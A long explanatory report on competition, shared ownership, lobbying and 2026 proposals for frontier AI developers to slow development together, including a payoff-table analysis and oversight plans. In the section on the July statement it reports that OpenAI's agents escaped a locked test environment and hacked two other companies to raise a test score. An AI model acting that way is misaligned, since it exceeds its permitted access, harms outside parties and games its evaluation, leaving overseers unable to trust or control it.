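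Google owns part of Anthropic, so it gains less than the full value of any customer it takes from Anthropic, which owns nothing in Google and has no such reason to hold back. Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. However, Microsoft used to pass 20 per cent of its revenue from OpenAI's models to OpenAI and now keeps all of it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*, which gives OpenAI more reason to sell to Microsoft's customers itself.

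The resellers also learn things that rivals would normally hide. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Google can see at least some of the private discounts that Anthropic gives large customers, and Microsoft sells both Claude and OpenAI's models, so it may see discounts on both sides. A company in that position could warn one developer about the other's offers, though it would risk its relationship with both.

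### Computing contracts

Anthropic had about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases at the end of September 2026, nearly all for computing. It must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. These minimum payments do little to reduce day-to-day competition from suppliers, because Google receives its $121.3 billion even if Gemini takes some of Claude's customers. But they give Google a reason to want Anthropic to survive, since a bankrupt customer could not pay.

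The commitments make restraint expensive for Anthropic. About $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months, while its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would come to $68 billion over a year. This gives Anthropic a strong incentive to win customers now, and would make it costly to join a long pause in releasing new models unless suppliers agreed to wait for their money. Broadcom has already agreed to some delay, accepting notes at 9 per cent interest in place of rent on up to $42 billion of equipment fees.

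SpaceXAI's contract with Anthropic is unusual because both companies train frontier models and SpaceXAI has no established business as a cloud provider. Anthropic can largely cancel it with 90 days' notice, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). The contract could reduce competition, because SpaceXAI's spare capacity made it likely to cut prices, and it cannot serve its own customers with computers it has rented to Anthropic. But Anthropic can use them to serve more customers, and total supply may be higher than if the computers stood idle.

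A supplier could also use its position to punish a customer that competes with it. If Anthropic undercut Google's models, Google could delay chips or offer worse terms at the next renewal. Like contact between rivals in several markets, that threat could discourage Anthropic from cutting its prices. Anthropic says that moving its work to other providers would be costly and slow, which makes the threat more credible. But Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceXAI, which weakens the threat.

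Chip suppliers benefit from competition between developers. Nvidia sells to most of them and earns more when they race to build larger data centres, so it has little reason to use its stakes in several of them to encourage restraint.

### The FTC's findings and the ban on shared directors

The US Federal Trade Commission began examining these arrangements in January 2024, when it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about them. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received substantial equity and, in some cases, a share of revenue, along with various rights to be consulted, exercise control or be the exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the money they received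 on their investors' cloud services.

The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing capacity and engineers, make it expensive for the developers in them to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lacked. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Anthropic's prospectus later supported the last two concerns, with warnings about the cost of changing provider and about what the cloud companies can see.

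American law is stricter about shared directors and officers than about shared investors. Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids anyone to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at once if both are above a certain size and the overlap in their sales is not trivial. The government does not have to prove that the arrangement raised prices. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, resigned from Apple's board in 2009 while the FTC was investigating the overlap between the two companies.

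Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. Microsoft had a non-voting observer at OpenAI's board meetings from late 2023 until July 2024. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI included claims under Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which restricts people from serving on the boards of competing companies. In January 2025 the FTC and the Department of Justice told the court that ending such board ties was not enough on its own to end the claims.

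The ban does not cover most of the ties in this market. It does not stop a company from owning shares in a rival, lending it money or supplying its computers, and how it applies to board observers is less settled than how it applies to directors. Anthropic has added its own rule for employees, who hold a special class of voting shares and lose them if they go to work for a competitor.

### Bryant v. Microsoft

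A lawsuit filed in California in October 2025 contains the most direct claim that one of these ties raised prices. In Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers suing Microsoft allege that an early agreement obliged OpenAI to buy all its computing from Microsoft, which was preparing a competing assistant, Copilot. They say Microsoft then held back capacity, making ChatGPT slower, more limited and more expensive than it should have been.

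As their main evidence, the subscribers allege in their complaint that OpenAI's token prices fell by 80 per cent immediately after Microsoft eased the restriction in June 2025 and let OpenAI buy computing from Google. They also allege that OpenAI's prices had been 136 to 200 times its competitors' during the price war that followed DeepSeek's entry early that year.

If the allegations are true, Microsoft could limit a rival's output without votes or a majority stake, by being its only supplier. But the timing of the price cut is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI attributed the June cut to more efficient software for running the model, and it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by as much in July 2026, under pressure from DeepSeek. The monthly price of a basic ChatGPT subscription did not fall. Several plaintiffs were still paying about $20 when they sued, so their case depends on showing that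 they would otherwise have received a better service for the money.

The complaint describes Microsoft's remaining power over OpenAI's supply as a continuing threat. Two weeks after the subscribers filed it, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts as part of the October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI has since added $100 billion to its commitments to Amazon.

### Investors who cannot pick a winner

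A simpler explanation for investors holding stakes in several developers is that they do not know which one will succeed. The evidence available to them kept changing. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, a model typically stayed among the five most used for only three weeks, by tmychow's calculation.

tmychow considers two reasons for backing five or more laboratories. An investor may expect a stable group of successful companies, or may have no conviction about the winner. The first would be reasonable if progress slowed and each developer found its own speciality. If larger models keep bringing large gains, tmychow expects the cost of staying at the frontier to drive most developers out, and most of these investments to become worthless. On that view, backing many laboratories is "simply indecisive".

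Indecision is a good explanation of why investors bought the stakes, but common ownership theory does not depend on their motives. A fund that bought into three developers out of uncertainty still gains if the three stop undercutting each other. It may gain even more from a cheaper race, since it bears part of each developer's costs and is indifferent to which one wins.

The investors' actions are harder to reconcile with softer competition, because they have given each developer billions of dollars to outspend the others. Google's money and chips helped build Anthropic, one of Gemini's strongest competitors, and without them there might be one fewer frontier developer. Google could also afford to compete in ways that reduce the value of its investment. If a price war with Gemini cut the value of Google's Anthropic shares by a tenth, the loss at the offer price would be about $15 billion,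 or 0.4 per cent of Alphabet's market value.

Index funds will soon be a larger class of shared owner. They buy shares in every company in a stock index, so they already hold Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and will hold SpaceX and Anthropic once the indexes add them. They resemble the airlines' shareholders much more than venture firms do, except that founders now outvote them. At Anthropic, the founders' special share will eventually expire, according to thezvi. Fund managers with stakes in most of Anthropic's rivals could then hold many of the votes on ordinary matters, although the trust would still elect most of the directors.

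## Industry bodies and joint lobbying

Shared owners can weaken competition without doing anything, but a common political position requires someone to draft proposals, pay lobbyists and settle disagreements. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes manage this more easily than the public does. A favourable law benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others, and in a large group nearly everyone does.

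Suppose a licensing rule would be worth $100 million a year to each of four developers and would cost the 340 million residents of the United States $800 million a year in higher prices. If a lobbying campaign for the rule costs $5 million, any one of the four would gain by paying for all of it, so the campaign will probably go ahead even if the other three contribute nothing. Each resident would lose about $2.35 a year, which is too little to justify writing to Congress. The rule could pass even though the public would lose twice as much as the developers would gain.

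Lobbying costs little compared with what is at stake. Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), or about one dollar for every $8,000 of its revenue. A large but scattered majority is on the other side. An article in Lawfare reports that 80 per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety, even if progress slows.

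Olson's argument is weaker once an issue starts to decide votes. In an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of them had promised to investigate the technology companies.

### Why American law lets rivals lobby together

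Antitrust law prohibits the four developers from fixing prices but mostly leaves them free to lobby together. This protection is known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases.

In Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, a group of eastern railroads had run a publicity campaign against long-distance truckers, partly through civic groups that looked independent. The governor of Pennsylvania then vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the Sherman Act did not cover the campaign, even if the railroads wanted to destroy the truckers as competitors, because governments need to hear what people want and the Constitution protects the right to petition them. In United Mine Workers v. Pennington, decided in 1965, a small coal company claimed that the large ones and the miners' union had jointly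 pressed the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that small mines could not afford. The Court held that this joint lobbying did not violate antitrust law either. If large AI developers jointly asked for safety rules that small developers could not afford, they would have much the same defence.

The protection does not cover companies that use the official process itself to obstruct a rival, for example by filing baseless objections to every licence it applies for. It does not cover boycotts either. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had together refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. Four developers may therefore ask for a law together, but they take a much greater legal risk if they jointly withhold their models until they get it.

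The antitrust protection for petitioning government often does not cover private standard-setting either. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with people who voted against approving plastic conduit. Many local governments copied the association's code into law, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the companies were still subject to antitrust law because they had won the vote inside a private body. Antitrust liability for a joint body of AI developers may therefore depend on whether it only advises the government or writes its own rules.

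### The Frontier Model Forum and other joint bodies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, but xAI did not. The founders and several philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to a fund for outside safety research. The Forum publishes reports on topics such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

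In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Forum does not publish what they share. Keeping some of this secret is sensible, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others and would help attackers. The secrecy also means outsiders have to trust the members to share nothing else.

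Sharing information about capabilities could help developers slow down together as well as improve safety. A developer that warns the others about a dangerous new capability also reveals roughly how advanced its unreleased models are. Such warnings would not be enough to sustain a joint slowdown, but they would remove one obstacle, which is that rivals cannot normally see one another's research.

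Most joint work on technical standards is less worrying. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to maintain shared standards for connecting AI agents to other software. Standards like these make it easier for customers to switch developers, which strengthens competition. Meta and IBM had already founded a separate group, the AI Alliance, which promotes open models and has opposed some laws that Anthropic supports.

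### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a much stronger joint body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces the rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can change its rules. Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

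Under Hassabis's plan, the leading developers would pay for a body that tests the most powerful models. They would submit each model at least 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model sold in the United States. The board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the industry if necessary.

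People who seldom agree supported the plan. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought it better than direct government regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

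The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them. Steele (2026) argued in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

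FINRA's record gives the critics some support. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, counted at least 13 that qualified. Kahn also reports that a former head of enforcement at FINRA thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

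The plan then lost its proposed federal oversight when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to start the body on their own by early 2027, under the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undecided, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

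Thomas would have the government decide which companies count as frontier developers, warning that established companies would draw the line to suit themselves. Independent board members would outnumber the industry's, partly to stop companies that own shares in one another from voting together. Google, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic. Supervision matters because three developers that set up the body themselves can copy these protections or leave them out.

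Even in Thomas's version, foreign developers would have to obey the rules without a vote, and companies that deploy open-weight models would have no part in the body. He has good reasons to exclude them, since Chinese companies could not be allowed to take part in secret tests of hacking ability, but the members would still be writing rules for their strongest competitors.

A supervised body would also give the government more power. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally favours less regulation, describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission gradually took over many of FINRA's decisions, although FINRA can still punish brokers and in effect shut them out of the market. An AI self-regulator could become the kind of single point of control that Cotton-Barratt feared.

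California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have the state license several private bodies, rather than one, to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. Ball (2025) set out the same approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that competing bodies could try different methods. Competition would make it harder for any one body to control the industry, but developers might choose the most lenient one. Ball's plan therefore includes safeguards to keep the bodies from lowering their standards to attract developers. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state.

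On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It also commits them to meet regularly to develop safety standards, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The accord has no legal force, although the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. In December the signers agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

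### Whether the developers want the same laws

The accord is one of the few political documents that all five leading American developers have signed, but their positions on laws have differed. In the table, a dash means that the company itself took no prominent position.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (safety duties, vetoed) | Against | Cautiously in favour after amendments | Against | Against | Musk in favour |
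| EU code of practice for AI models, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed only the safety chapter |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Asked that compliance with federal or European rules count instead | In favour | — | Called it a positive step once it was law | — |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | In favour once the governor signed it | In favour once the governor signed it | — | Co-founded the AI Alliance, which was against | — |
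| Federal law overriding state AI laws | In favour, March 2025 | Against a ten-year ban on state laws, June 2025 | In favour, March 2025 | Funds campaigns against state AI laws | Sued to block Colorado's AI Act |
| Industry self-regulator, 2026 | Helping to plan it | Helping to plan it | Proposed it | — | Musk called it a good starting point |

The five do not form a single bloc on legislation. Meta and Anthropic have usually been on opposite sides, and Musk has acted independently. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have moved closer together. In 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed a state safety law that Anthropic cautiously favoured, but by late 2026 the three were designing a joint regulator. They had similar reasons to change their minds, including a run of serious safety incidents and new state laws, so the change does not show that they coordinated from the start.

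Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about the details of federal regulation in June 2026, when each published its own plan. Google's plan followed the FINRA model, OpenAI's built on the existing government testing centre, and Anthropic's decided which companies to cover partly by their finances. These differences affect who pays and who decides, so they are a better measure of how united the companies are than their general support for regulation.

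SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains. The Illinois law therefore requires something the accord's signers had promised to do voluntarily.

The companies have been most divided over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies that operate nationally would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, but a weak federal law that overrode strong state ones would leave them less regulated. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban.

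The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a "floor" instead, so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, had also failed to stop a broad AI law in Connecticut, which suggests that rich companies can lose even when they agree with one another. Its president, Matt Schruers, says the priority is a harmonised national approach, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

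### Lobbying and campaign money

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together reported $5.79 million, a quarterly record for each. Nvidia calculates its spending under a different rule, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

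The newer companies are quickly catching up with Google and Microsoft in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in earlier years.

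The subjects they lobbied on overlap only partly. Anthropic listed child safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Listing a subject does not show whether a company supports or opposes a particular clause, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, so the filings cannot show whether rivals were asking for the same thing.

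Campaign money shows developers' disagreements more clearly, and the sums are much larger. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta started its own committees, including one in California with $20 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules.

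These groups have fought each other directly. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress, while groups linked to Public First Action supported him. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's donation is a clear exception, but the company's opponents have had several times as much to spend.

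### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear, and blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Sacks wants less regulation and von Thun wants more of it from public institutions, but their accusation rests on much the same four premises:

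1. The leading developers would gain from rules that raise their competitors' costs or keep competing models off the market.
2. The rules they ask for would do this.
3. Their lobbying makes such rules more likely.
4. Other rules could protect the public equally well and do less harm to competition.

The developers clearly have a motive, since cheap open-weight models are taking business from them. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, calls the timing of their demands "very suspicious". It is less clear that they can get what they want, given their defeats over pre-emption and the stalled executive order.

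The effect of the rules is harder to judge. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), by the policy adviser Eric Miller in the Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic can afford complex compliance work and a ten-person start-up cannot. That would be a strong objection to a law that covered start-ups, but SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If compliance cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), a company just above that threshold would spend about 2 per cent of its revenue on it. Anthropic would spend a much smaller share, but the start-up would be exempt from those duties.

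Ball points out that if the law defines frontier models by a fixed amount of computing, cheaper computing will eventually bring much smaller companies above the threshold. Revenue thresholds avoid this problem.

Miller's case is stronger on open-weight models. Amodei has proposed that the federal government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. A developer can correct a failure after release if it only sells access to the model, but it cannot take back published weights. Other people can also remove an open model's safeguards, so a test that accounts for this would be much harder for open models to pass. Open models pose a real danger, and banning them would also remove the main limit on the leading developers' prices.

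The usual reply is that the developers sincerely fear what they are building. Von Thun says that many of these views are "very genuinely held", and Loke thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial worries. The economist Bruce Yandle described this combination of motives in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegally while the shops were closed. In an AI company, the same person may have both kinds of motive. Sincerity is therefore a defense against an accusation of bad faith, but it does not show that a rule is good for the public.

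Cases where safety and profit conflict would provide better evidence of developers' motives. A developer motivated mainly by safety should support rules that burden it more than its rivals, and should keep supporting them if open-weight models stop being a commercial threat. One seeking protection from competition would lose interest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European code, which officials and independent experts drafted. This is modest evidence against the accusation that they seek protection, but the companies had commented on the drafts and wanted to keep selling in Europe.

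Legislatures could publish the amendments that companies request in private. These would reveal more than the companies' public statements, since a company can praise a bill while asking for an exemption that suits only itself. Governments could also offer the leading developers a rule that gives the same protection with less harm to competition. Thomas suggests a public register of open-weight models that have passed government-funded safety tests. A developer worried mainly about dangerous models should welcome the register, while one that wanted to keep cheaper rivals out would have reason to oppose it.

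## The 2026 proposals to slow development together

In the second half of 2026, several frontier developers called for the whole industry to slow down. Any of them could have slowed down alone, and some did for a few weeks. They wanted joint action because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals.

### The payoffs of slowing and racing

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each developer, counting profit and the value of avoiding a disaster. A's number comes first.

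| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B would both rather slow down together (3 each) than race (1 each). But if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing, and if B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. B faces the same choice, so both race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. A developer that slows alone may lose more than a few customers. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, one outcome Altman described to OpenAI's staff was a single company that "melts everyone else's GPUs", meaning the chips its rivals depend on.

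A lone lead may be worth less than 4, because a disaster caused by the leader would hurt the leader too. If the lead is worth 2, each developer does best by slowing when the other slows, and the only problem is trust. A developer should slow if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Executives who say they would slow down if everyone did may be in this position, but an executive whose company would gain 4 by racing alone also has reason to say this.

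Several measures could change the payoffs in the table:

- **Conditional promises.** Each developer promises to slow down for as long as the other does. If each could see at once what the other was doing, neither could race alone for long, and the choice would be between 3 and 1. The promise is worth little if cheating stays hidden.
- **Outside inspection.** Suppose inspectors have an even chance of discovering a secret training run early enough for the other developer to start racing again. Racing alone is then worth the average of 4 and 1, or 2.5, which is less than 3. Any chance of discovery above one in three is enough. Inspection does not help developers that already expect each other to race.
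- **Law.** If the expected penalty for racing is worth more than 1, slowing is the better choice whatever the other developer does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a law needs inspectors too.

Amodei relies partly on reputation, in what he calls a "race to the top". He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the table, slowing would be the better choice only if the staff and customers a cautious developer attracts were worth more than 1.

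The table also leaves out developers other than A and B. If they keep going while A and B wait, slowing together is worth less than 3. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A joint American slowdown of several months could therefore use up much of that lead.

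### Why a secret training run is hard to detect

Rivals usually learn of a price cut within weeks, because they see the new price or lose sales. A training run doesn't affect rivals' sales until the developer releases the model, possibly months after training ends. By then they have lost the time they spent waiting.

Developers could watch for large purchases of chips or electricity, but from outside, a data centre that trains models is hard to distinguish from one that answers customers' questions. A developer could also stop training, keep improving its methods and then train a much stronger model as soon as the slowdown ended. Rivals would have to agree on whether that was cheating.

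In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models to concentrate on safety, which it says had a "real competitive cost". It has complained that it often has to make such choices without knowing how careful its rivals are, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The records that would reassure a developer's rivals also show how it trains its models, which would help those rivals. A developer is therefore unlikely to show these records to competitors, but it might show them to an outsider who reports only the conclusions. Most of the 2026 proposals depend on such outsiders.

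### From the July statement to the White House Accord

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. According to Axios, he also told a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared for new capabilities.

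On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs another company. The signatories signed as individuals and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported the idea as a company, but put the need for pacing "at some point in the future", according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

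Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was more urgent. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

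His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
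3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), and OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators. Hassabis's July plan for a self-regulator already included a power to slow the industry. So the heads of four of the five leading American developers had expressed support for some form of pacing, but none had agreed with another to delay a particular model.

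The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives most of the text. The accord's four duties are internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports. Unlike Amodei's essay, the accord doesn't limit the rate of progress. It makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and the signatories' only joint promise is to meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

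Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Meta was therefore willing to accept audits in an accord that did not limit how fast it developed AI.

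In November Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and six other AI companies signed a declaration in Paris with six governments. They promised to allow some independent testing, warn others early of dangers and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

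### The two essays of 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals within hours of each other on 30 November. Amodei asked for legislation requiring developers to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models and could block training or release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Regulators could also hold back models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards caught up.

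Amodei's most specific proposal was a speed limit that would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successor. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei compared this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it sped up work on the next one.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement among the laboratories. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the agreement would limit how intelligent AI may become and require safeguards before each increase. Altman and Brockman argued that even an AI that shared human values perfectly might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved.

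To measure progress, they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. Pachocki conceded that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Scores are hard to compare partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although they predicted the passage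 equally well. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also need to use the same test passages, which none of the models had seen in training.

OpenAI promised to publish its scores. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it or what would happen to one that did not. In terms of the payoff table, they proposed a conditional promise without inspection or a penalty, while Amodei asked for a conditional promise with both.

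### What each company did alone, and what outsiders can check

Along with publishing its essay, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. If a developer keeps its place at the frontier for four months, six weeks is about a third of that time. But Anthropic went on selling its existing models, so it will bear most of the cost when the new model arrives late.

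Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. When a new model advances the frontier, the company bars its use in research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from building capabilities to safety and alignment.

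The table separates these steps from the joint commitments.

| Step | Who took it | Kind of step | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
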